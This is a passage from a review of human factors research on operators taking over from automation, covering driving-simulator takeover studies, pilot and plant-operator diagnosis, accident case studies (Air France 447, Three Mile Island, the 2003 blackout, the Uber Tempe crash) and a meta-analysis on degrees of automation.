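For the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), researchers tested 97 people in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. The car drove itself along a motorway for two to four minutes while they read, did a puzzle, ate, drank, used a phone or did nothing in particular. The researchers told them to take over as soon as they felt "ready and safe to do so".

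Drivers took about three to five seconds on average to take over, depending on the activity. From the takeover request until 30 seconds into manual driving, they looked at the road for more than 20 seconds and at the mirrors for only about 0.6 seconds. They were supposed to slow down for roadworks or speed up as congestion cleared, but 16.6% of the London participants and 10.4% of the Loughborough participants failed to reach the target speed.

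Many people also kept doing what they had been doing. Of the drivers who had been playing on a handheld phone, only 12% in London fully stopped and put it away, compared with 83% at Loughborough. The London drivers got control as soon as they used the wheel or pedals, whereas those at Loughborough first had to say "Ready to drive". Having to say this may have prompted them to put the phone down, and it lengthened their average takeover by only 0.7 seconds. However, the two groups and simulators differed in other ways, so this explanation needs a proper test.

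A planned handover can allow much more time. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues gave 16 people either 5 or 50 seconds' notice and did not let them take over early. After the longer notice, the drivers controlled their speed better and showed more appropriate awareness in the first minute of manual driving. But drivers who had not been playing a game during the automated phase kept their position in the lane less well for the first ten seconds, the opposite of what one would expect if distraction were the main problem. Pampel and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that drivers may need up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car.

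The table converts the main results to distances travelled at 28 m/s. The measures differ, and the drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' study were travelling faster than 28 m/s, so the rows are not stages in one driver's takeover.

| Result | Time | Distance at 28 m/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of game players have their hands on the wheel | 6–7 s | 168–196 m | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Knowledge of where the other cars are levels off | 7–12 s | 196–336 m | Lu and colleagues |
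| 90% of game players have checked a mirror and their speed | 12–15 s | 336–420 m | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Judgements of relative speed are still improving | 20 s | 560 m | Lu and colleagues |
| Control of the car is stable, at the latest | 40 s | 1,120 m | Pampel and colleagues |

It is less clear how much harm drivers do by acting before they understand the situation. In Kuehn and colleagues' study, drivers who had used the automation braked for hazards as quickly as those driving by hand, and had collisions and other critical events about as often. In *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Louw (2017) found that drivers who were further out of the loop took over later but controlled the car no worse afterwards. Louw suggested that starting to avoid the hazard early enough may matter more for safety than taking over quickly.

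These results make sense when the hazard is straight ahead. A driver can usually brake for an obstacle without knowing what is in the next lane, but needs to know before moving into that lane. Acting without full understanding is therefore much less dangerous when one simple action is nearly always safe. Drivers can usually brake, but pilots and plant operators often have no such action.

### Fast averages and slow drivers

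Most takeover studies measure the time from the takeover request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first action. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average times from 129 such studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives the mean of these averages as 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 28 m/s travels 76 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

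Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner in urgent situations, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

Takeover times vary with urgency, which makes the averages hard to interpret. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues cite, reported mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. At the extremes, people braked after 0.87 seconds when they saw a red stop sign, but took 19.8 seconds when a countdown gave them a minute. Takeover time therefore depends on how long people choose to take as well as how long they need. People who act after one second under pressure may not yet understand the situation. In an experiment that Lu and colleagues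 cite, drivers braked and steered more abruptly when they were five seconds from a stationary object than when they were seven seconds away.

Liang and colleagues suggest judging a handover by its "takeover buffer", the time budget minus the takeover time. A negative buffer means the driver acted too late. A positive buffer does not guarantee safety, because takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. The driver may still have to carry out most of the manoeuvre and take in much of the traffic.

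Average takeover times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are. Takeover times have a lower limit near zero but no real upper limit, so the distribution has a long upper tail. In the Department for Transport study, individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. Londoners who had been reading a magazine took 4.33 seconds on average, with a median of 3.5. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for reaction times, about 5% took more than ten seconds, the limit in the rules for automated lane keeping. At that rate, if a fleet of such cars issued 10,000 takeover requests a day, drivers would miss the limit about 500 times.

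Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times tend to rise together, so situations that slow the average driver also produce the largest differences between drivers. In Kuehn and colleagues' simulation, some drivers had not taken over after ten seconds, when the car stopped by itself.

Small experiments can also easily miss rare failures. In one experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, a simulated car travelling at 45 mph returned control to the driver 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a lane closure on a bend. The 27 participants had no other task, and most had been watching the road. Three of the nine participants given two seconds failed to stay in their lane. One left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator.

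Everyone with five or eight seconds got through, but with no failures among nine people, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28%. The result also applies only to attentive drivers, since many people who have been playing a game do not have their hands on the wheel after five seconds. Some people with eight seconds were confused about why the car had handed over control, because they could not yet see the lane closure. An early warning gives drivers more time, but they may use some of it to look for the reason.

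### Startle and alarm floods

A sudden loud alarm or a jolt can startle an operator. The operator's muscles tense, their heart speeds up, and for the next few seconds they may think less clearly or act on impulse. Surprise can occur without a sudden noise or movement. *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures in Highly Automated Fourth Generation Aircraft* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) describes it as perceiving a mismatch between expectation and reality. An operator can be startled and surprised at once, as when an autopilot disconnects without warning on a quiet night flight, which happened to the crew of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

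A three-second delay from startle uses up most of a five-second time budget, but hardly matters if the operator has an hour. Startle is difficult to study in a simulator because volunteers expect something to go wrong. None of the driving experiments above measured startle separately, so their takeover times do not show how much longer a startled driver would take.

An operator may also have to diagnose the fault during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. These alarms may all be correct, unlike the false alarms from noisy sensors. One fault can disturb many measurements, each with its own alarm, as the faulty sensor did on Lion Air flight 610.

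Suppose a power supply fails in a plant and sets off 40 alarms. The operator needs five seconds to read each one, and only one names the power supply. If that alarm is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the operator takes about 100 seconds on average to reach it, and new alarms may push it off the screen before then. Bainbridge therefore recommended some form of alarm analysis. A computer might group the 40 alarms under the power supply, but it could do this only for combinations of alarms that its designers had thought of.

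### Fixation on the wrong diagnosis

When two faults occur together, operators can wrongly blame the more obvious one for the effects of the other. Mohrmann and colleagues studied this problem with 20 working Airbus A330 pilots, who flew in crews of two on a simulated flight from Europe to the Caribbean. The A330's computers normally manage the fuel with almost no help from the pilots. One of the two fuel computers was out of service before departure, which the rules allow. During the flight, the crew lost all automatic fuel management. The researchers also introduced a fuel leak of 1.5 kg per second, which this failure was meant to mask.

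Crews can detect a fuel leak by adding the fuel the engines have burned to the fuel left in the tanks and comparing the total with the fuel at takeoff. A shortfall probably means a leak, but after a computer failure it might also mean that the figures are wrong.

Even a perfectly rational crew could take some time to change its mind. Suppose the crew initially considers a computer error 19 times as likely as a leak, and then finds three independent pieces of evidence, each four times as likely with a leak as with a computer error. The probability of a leak rises from 5% to 17% after the first piece, 46% after the second and 77% after the third. If each piece takes five minutes to find, the aircraft loses 1,350 kg of fuel before the crew has all three. Real people tend to be even slower because of what psychologists call fixation, in which they look for evidence that supports their first explanation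 and find reasons to dismiss the rest.

Each session ended when the crew had run out of ideas for diagnosing the problem and announced where it would land. The researchers then calculated how much fuel would be left on landing. The best crew would have had about 4,470 kg. Two crews would have had only 512 and 410 kg, enough for another 30 to 70 nautical miles at the rates the crews were burning fuel. Another would have run out before landing. The crews lost between 41% and 94% of the fuel that could leak out, and flew 6% to 49% further than they needed to reach the nearest suitable airport.

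Some crews waited for further warnings, although the system that should have helped them had failed. Some assumed that the checklists would solve the problem, but following them changed the state of the aircraft and made the fault harder to understand. Others misread slow changes, kept relying on a wrong memory of a display or settled on a wrong diagnosis. Some pilots trusted the automation too much, while others hurt their performance by always blaming the computer. The better crews understood how fuel systems work, read a checklist through before starting it, assumed the worst and checked each other's actions.

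These crews had far more time than any driver in the takeover experiments, but they lacked a correct diagnosis, and acting faster at the controls would not have helped. The experiment does not show that automation caused their mistakes, because no crew faced the same leak with a manual fuel system. The researchers identified helpful behaviours by comparing crews that ranked next to each other, and with only ten crews, some of the differences between them must be due to chance. The range of outcomes is more convincing, because pilots who were all qualified to fly the A330 and faced essentially the same fault ended with anything from a comfortable fuel reserve to empty tanks. Experience and rank did not directly explain the differences in outcome.

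### Correcting too much

An operator who has chosen the right response must also get its size and timing right. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. A skilled operator who has spent months monitoring may lose the feel for the size and timing of corrections and control the plant like a beginner.

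The swings come from delay. Suppose that a tank is 10 degrees too hot. The operator reads the temperature once a minute and adjusts the cooling to remove a share, g, of the error. If each adjustment takes two minutes to have its effect, then

error next minute = error now − g × error one minute ago.

| Share corrected at each reading | Start | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 5 min | 6 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
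| 25% | +10 | +10 | +7.5 | +5 | +3.1 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| 120% | +10 | +10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | +5.2 | +19.1 |

If each adjustment worked within a minute, a single correction of the full error would solve the problem. With the longer delay, the operator sees no improvement after the first minute and makes the same correction again, although the first was already enough. If the operator keeps correcting the full error, the temperature swings indefinitely between 10 degrees too hot and 10 degrees too cold. Correcting slightly more than the full error makes the swings grow.

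Skilled operators know how large a correction to make and how long it will take to work, so they can make it once and wait. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who are out of practice have to rely on feedback, which is hard to interpret during a fault. If the temperature swings, for example, the cause may be the fault or the operator's own corrections. These operators also have to take further action to undo their mistakes, which adds to their workload when it is already high.

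Something similar may have happened to the drivers who had only two seconds before the lane closure. Their steering angle varied more than twice as much as that of drivers who had five seconds, partly because the shorter time required a sharper manoeuvre.

### What simulators cannot show

Nearly all of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used driving simulators. Participants know a takeover will come and often experience several within an hour, while the owner of a real car may go months without one. Because people get faster after earlier takeovers, the experiments probably underestimate how long a first real one would take. Real danger could also make people react sooner, freeze or overreact, but a simulator cannot show which because nobody in it is at risk.

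Most of these experiments also begin with a clear takeover request. Kuehn and colleagues assumed that the automation would detect every situation it could not handle and never give a false alarm. When real automation fails to detect a fault, it gives no request, and the driver may take much longer to notice the problem or never notice it.

The simulator can affect the results more than what the researchers set out to study. In the Department for Transport study, drivers approaching the roadworks took 14 to 19 seconds on average to slow to the target speed in London, but only about 3 to 5 seconds at Loughborough. The difference between the simulators was just as large when drivers had been doing nothing beforehand. Some of the London participants said the steering felt too light or too stiff, and 57% of them swerved at the roadworks when they had been doing nothing beforehand. No participant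 first drove the whole route by hand, so the researchers could not distinguish poor awareness from difficulty with the simulator. Comparisons between activities in the same simulator are therefore more reliable than the exact times.

Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But the drivers were probably test drivers, whose job was to watch the road and be ready to intervene, so their times are a poor guide to how long a car owner would need after an hour of reading.

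## What happened in accidents where operators did not understand the fault?

Accidents involve the real surprise and danger that simulators lack, and investigators can often establish what the instruments showed and what the operators said. But investigators cannot rerun the accident with a better display or a different crew, so their findings about causes depend partly on judgement.

### Air France 447

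Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The aircraft measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow, and ice crystals probably blocked them. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, according to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

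| Time since disconnection | What the aircraft did | What the crew could see or hear | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected | A loud disconnection warning, then a sharp fall in the displayed speed | The pilot flying took control and pulled the nose up |
| 11 s | It climbed and slowed down | Wrong speeds and a series of fault messages | The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
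| 46 s | It approached a stall | A continuous stall warning, then shaking | The pilot flying chose maximum thrust and kept pulling up |
| 1 min 37 s | It fell at about 10,000 feet per minute | The stall warning stopped | The pilot flying said "I have the impression we have speed", and the captain returned |
| 4 min 23 s | It hit the sea | Warnings to pull up | Nobody had identified the stall |

The computers detected almost at once that the measured speeds disagreed, a check that MCAS lacked on the 737 MAX. They stopped relying on the speeds and switched to a mode in which they no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. But the display showed no message that the speeds were unreliable. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of mode, and had to work out the common cause themselves. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the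 first 46 seconds.

The BEA attributes the first sharp pull on the controls to startle and a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. It could not establish why the pilot flying kept pulling up. He may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he reduced thrust shortly before the long stall warning and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. One of the messages gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The copilots had learned in training to associate shaking with both a stall and excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

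Two features of the cockpit may have made the correct response, lowering the nose, look wrong. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and then reappeared with an instruction to raise the nose. The stall warning, which was more misleading, stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall because the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then pulled up and the warning stopped.

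The original fault, incorrect speed readings, lasted 29 seconds on the left display, 54 on the standby display and at most 61 on the right. The aircraft left its safe flying range in less than a minute. The BEA judged that by about two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered. The captain therefore had about 20 seconds to diagnose a stall that he had not seen develop.

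It is hard to say which level of awareness failed. The copilots noticed the loss of the speed readings within 11 seconds but did not connect it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They never mentioned the stall warning, and the BEA could not rule out that they had failed to identify it among the other sounds. That would be partly an error of perception, whereas hearing the warning and dismissing it would be an error of comprehension.

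Neither copilot had trained for manual flying or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. Their most recent exercise with unreliable airspeed had produced no fault messages, so it looked quite different from what they saw that night. Airbus and Air France already knew that ice could block the airspeed probes, but Air France modified its first aircraft only on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. The European regulator had decided not to make the change mandatory.

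The BEA listed a sequence of causes that began with inconsistent airspeed readings, continued with the pilots' control inputs and ended with their failure to diagnose the stall. It attributed these to a lack of training, confusing displays, poor coordination under stress and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

French courts have since disagreed about legal responsibility. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash. Airways Magazine's *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the Paris appeals court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026). The verdict doesn't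 contradict the BEA's finding that the crew mishandled the aircraft, because the court had to decide who was legally at fault, while the BEA looked for every cause that someone could fix.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as it should have, and a relief valve opened to release the rising pressure. The valve then failed to close, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated the accident.

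| Time since the pumps stopped | What the plant did | What the operators could see | What they believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 14 seconds | The relief valve stuck open, and two closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators | An indicator for the relief valve's closing signal, and lights for the two closed valves, one of them under a maintenance tag | The relief valve was shut and the emergency water was flowing |
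| 2 to 5 minutes | Emergency cooling of the reactor started automatically, and the operators cut it back | A rising water level in the pressuriser and falling pressure | The reactor had too much water |
| 8 minutes | Water reached the steam generators | The lights for the closed valves | An operator found the closed valves and opened them |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stopped | Signs that the relief valve might be leaking | The operators closed a backup valve |

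The relief valve's indicator showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, but operators naturally took it to mean that the valve was closed. A sensor on the valve itself would have revealed the difference between the command and the result. Computer-based monitoring systems use simple differences of this kind, called residuals.

The water level in the pressuriser also misled the operators. This tank is connected to the reactor and controls the pressure of the cooling water. With the valve at its top stuck open, the pressure dropped, water boiled elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. No instrument directly showed how much water covered the core. The operators had been trained to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which made sense given what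 they believed. About half the core eventually melted.

They had evidence against this belief. The falling pressure did not fit a reactor that was too full, and the pipe below the relief valve was hot. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so a hot pipe looked normal to the operators.

The control room had similar problems before the accident. According to the President's Commission, a shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. With that many always lit, an operator can learn very little from any one of them. Inspectors also found many instruments out of calibration and tags hanging on the panels, and the plant had no systematic handover between shifts.

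Other investigations had named operator error as the fundamental cause, because the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would then have been minor, but thought this did not explain why the operators had reduced the cooling. It found that equipment failures had started the accident, that deficient training had left the staff unprepared to recognise the plant's condition, and that the operators' improper actions had then made the accident serious.

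This is perhaps the clearest of the four cases of wrong comprehension. The operators read the pressuriser level correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Paying more attention to that gauge would only have made them more confident in that conclusion.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy was running its part of the grid with an alarm system that had stopped working (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004).

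| Time | What happened on the grid | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The grid was within its limits | The alarm software stopped, and nothing told them so |
| 15:05 | The first major line touched a tree and disconnected | No alarm sounded |
| 15:32 | A second major line disconnected | No alarm sounded |
| 15:41 | A third major line disconnected | Phone calls suggested that something was wrong, and a member of staff realised that the computers were not updating |
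| 16:05 | A fourth major line disconnected, and the failure began to spread out of control | They still had no clear picture of the grid |

FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to know when to look more closely. When the alarm software stopped, their screens looked much as they did during normal operation. The company's computer staff knew that some servers had failed, and they restarted them, but they did not tell the operators or check with them that the alarms were working again.

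A long silence from an alarm system can be evidence that it has failed, although people rarely treat it that way. Suppose a control room normally gets an alarm every ten minutes on average, at random times, and the alarm system fails on one afternoon in a thousand. After 51 minutes without an alarm, there is about a 14% chance that the system has failed. After 78 minutes, the chance is about 71%. These figures are only illustrative, but an operator who kept track of the silence might have had good reason to test the alarms by the time the second line disconnected. A computer could automatically send a test alarm every minute.

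The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes how the Midwest grid operator in Indiana, which oversaw the wider region and could have acted as a backup, also failed to detect the emerging trouble. It had a program that estimated the state of the grid from many measurements, but an analyst had switched off the program's automatic mode to correct an error and then forgotten to switch it back on. This was unrelated to the other monitor's failure that same afternoon.

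Discovering that the alarms had failed was not enough to restore the operators' awareness. They had about 24 minutes between the third and fourth line failures, but they still had to work out which lines were out and what losing another would do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the final investigation concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. Cutting off customers is a drastic step that operators would be unlikely to take without clearly understanding the danger.

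The Task Force grouped the causes under four headings:

- inadequate understanding of the system
- inadequate situational awareness
- inadequate tree trimming
- inadequate diagnostic support from the regional coordinators

The first and last of these show why a working alarm might not have been enough. FirstEnergy did not know how close its grid was to collapse even under normal conditions, so its operators might have known that a line was lost and still underestimated the danger.

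The North American Electric Reliability Council, which set voluntary standards for the industry, rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It attributed the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. That is a reasonable way to decide who should fix the problem, but the failed alarm processor is still worth studying for a designer because it explains why trained people took no action for most of an hour while the lines went out.

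### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car's sensors detected Herzberg in time to stop, but the software did not predict the collision until just over a second before it happened. The main source for the software's behaviour is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

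| Time before impact | What the software did | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changed several times between vehicle, bicycle and other | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | The software predicted a collision but held back from braking for one second | Looking up at about this time |
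| 0.2 s | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | The operator's steering disengaged the system | Turning the wheel |

The software had no category for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so its predictions left out measurements, collected over several seconds, that showed her moving across the road. A simpler program that tracked any moving object, regardless of type, might have predicted the collision sooner.

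The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. Braking hard at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 27 metres, which it covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed. To avoid the collision, hard braking therefore had to begin within about 4.2 seconds of the first radar detection. Braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late to avoid hitting her, but it could have cut the impact speed to roughly 26 km/h. The car hit her at about 63 km/h. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent violent braking after false alarms, and it relied on the operator to act during the pause.

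The operator told investigators soon after the crash that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It identified the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the automation, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

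The board also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and lacking measures against complacency. Streetsblog USA reports that investigators found no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, and that Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one five months before the crash. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking because it was incompatible with the self-driving system. The board listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing as further contributing factors.

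A better display would not have helped the operator in the Tempe crash, because she was looking at a phone. An earlier alert might have, although it would have left her only a few seconds to look up and brake. The crash involved misconduct, but it also had to do with automation, because Uber had asked one person to watch a car that nearly always drove correctly. Even motivated volunteers have lapses at that task. Her distraction was extreme, and the company had few means of noticing or preventing it.

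After the crash, Uber changed the software. It told the board that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

### How common is this pattern?

Four famous accidents can show how awareness fails, but not how often. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists 26 aircraft accidents and incidents that involved automation. A later analysis of the list, published in defence of the out-of-the-loop theory, attributed 58% of the events (15 of 26) to operators who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. It also found confusion about the automation in 27% and difficulty directing it in 36%, with some events in more than one group.

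The events on the list come from a 1996 report by the Federal Aviation Administration and a collection of instructive accidents, and all but two happened between 1972 and 1996. Both sources include them because of the problems they illustrate, not as a random sample. Like Endsley's 88%, the 58% is therefore a share of selected cases and does not measure the risk on an ordinary flight.

The result also depends heavily on how people define the categories. Funk, Lyall and Riley compiled a 1995 classification of problems with cockpit automation, reproduced by Gawron, from research, accident and incident reports, and a survey of experts. About 2% of the citations concerned pilots being out of the control loop, and another 2% concerned automation reducing their situation awareness. Poorly designed interfaces accounted for 23%. Both classifications could be right, because a pilot's failure to notice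 something on a bad display can count as an awareness problem in one and a display problem in the other.

Voluntary reports have another bias. The FAA's team found that pilots' lack of awareness of the active automatic mode was a factor in only 6% of reports. It suggested that the figure was low because people have difficulty reporting what they never noticed.

Operators can also lose vital information without any fault in the automation. On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. Less than two minutes earlier, a controller had told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling to runway 33". According to NPR's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026), the NTSB believes the crew could not hear the word "circling". That word described the turn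 that would bring the jet across the river towards the helicopter's route.

The Army's own report, completed in May 2026, named two broken radio transmissions as the key factor (Shepardson, 2026, *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision*). Altimeter errors and bright local lighting also contributed (Slayton, 2026, *Army finds ‘several systematic failures’ contributed to DC helicopter crash*). As with FirstEnergy's alarms, the crew may have had no sign that anything was missing. But the automation had not failed, and more manual flying would not have restored the missing word. This accident should therefore not be counted as evidence against automation, even though it involved poor awareness.

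### When operators recovered from the same faults

Gawron's list includes three events in which pilots tried to lower the nose of an Airbus while the stabiliser was pushing it up. The crews regained control near Moscow in 1991, after the aircraft pitched up and down violently, and at Paris-Orly in September 1994, after it stalled. At Nagoya in April 1994, the aircraft stalled and crashed. Acting against the automation therefore did not always lead to disaster, but the three flights differed in too many ways to show why two of the crews recovered.

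In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse operators saw the water level rise and wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 22 minutes at Three Mile Island, and the reactor suffered no damage.

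Davis-Besse avoided fuel damage partly because its operators diagnosed the fault faster, but also because the reactor was running at 9% of full power, so the core produced much less heat and the operators had more time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. According to the President's Commission, neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed on the correct response to other plants before the accident at Three Mile Island.

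The BEA examined earlier flights on which airliners had lost their speed readings in cruise, as flight 447 later did. None of those crews applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and nearly all who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. Even so, none of the aircraft strayed significantly from its flight path.

These crews do not seem to have understood the fault much better than the crew of flight 447. The main difference was what they did while confused. An airliner in steady cruise will stay close to its speed and height for some time if the pilots keep roughly the same nose angle and thrust. The earlier crews did little to disturb their steady flight, and the speed readings came back. On flight 447, the pilot pulled up at once, which slowed the aircraft and left the crew with a second, more dangerous problem to diagnose.

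Because the earlier flights had stayed on course, Airbus, Air France and the authorities thought the existing procedure was controlling the risk. They concentrated on replacing the probes and did not recognise that crews were repeatedly failing to use the procedure.

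## Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Experiments can test whether operators cope better with a failure when the machine has been doing less, which accidents cannot show. Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues called this the lumberjack effect, after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall".

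The claim that each step up in automation should make a failure harder to handle is stronger than the claim that people do badly when they are out of the loop. Even if it is true, more automation can still be better overall. Suppose an extra degree of automation saves five minutes of work an hour and the automation fails once in 1,000 hours. The extra automation then saves 5,000 minutes between failures, so it is worthwhile unless it makes each failure worse by the equivalent of more than that. This is unlikely in an office but could easily happen in an aircraft.

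### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and ranked them again on each outcome. Conditions that did not differ significantly on an outcome received the same rank.

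Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and 0 if there is no consistent relation:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on the outcome).

For example, an experiment might compare manual work, low automation and high automation, and find that people do significantly better with high automation than in the other two conditions, which do not differ. Performance improves with automation in two of the three pairs of conditions and is tied in the third, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. The researchers then averaged tau across experiments.

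| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Results with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 | 12 better, 1 worse, 3 no different |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −0.337 | 5 worse, 1 better, 3 little or no different |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 5 lower, 2 higher, 4 no different |
| Workload | 12 | −0.242 | 6 lower, 2 higher, 4 no different |

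The evidence for the benefit in routine operation is convincing, but the costs are much less certain, because only half of the experiments measured manual performance after the automation failed, and their results were mixed. The published p-values were 0.031 for performance after a failure and 0.049 for awareness, both from one-sided tests, which consider only the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.06 and 0.10. For workload, the published p-value of 0.056 does not match the published test statistic (t = −1.284), which gives about 0.11 even in a one-sided test.

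The averages also do not measure how much worse people performed. An experiment with two conditions can score only +1, 0 or −1, whether the automation delayed people by a second or a minute. A small experiment can also easily score 0 when there is a real effect. In one of the 18, air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14), so it counted as no effect.

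The awareness result has another weakness. Some of the experiments asked people factual questions, but the researchers also counted errors, such as following the automation's wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. This invites the circular reasoning Flach warned about, in which lost awareness explains an error and the same error is evidence that awareness was lost.

### Between analysing and choosing

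Onnasch and colleagues suspected that the harm does not grow evenly with each degree of automation. They proposed a boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure, much stronger than in the full set.

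Their explanation, which Endsley and Kiris also gave for their navigation experiment, is that people have to work through a situation to choose an action, and stop doing so when the machine chooses for them. If the boundary is real, designers can let the computer diagnose faults where operators may have to take over, but should keep the operator involved in deciding what to do.

However, the evidence for the rule is too weak to justify a design standard, though the rule is a good hypothesis for a new experiment. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, so the −0.90 comes from those two alone. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary was found by searching the results afterwards for factors that might strengthen the effect.

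Onnasch and colleagues were more confident about the general effect, writing that conventional wisdom had become "statistical wisdom". Others still cite it that way. For example, *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) repeats that people are significantly worse at monitoring and at reacting to failures as the level of automation increases.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator

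Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), counted only four experiments that used anyone else. Only one of these, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure. Students who learned a task a few hours earlier have little of the knowledge that professionals use to work out what has gone wrong, so the effect might be smaller or absent in a real control room.

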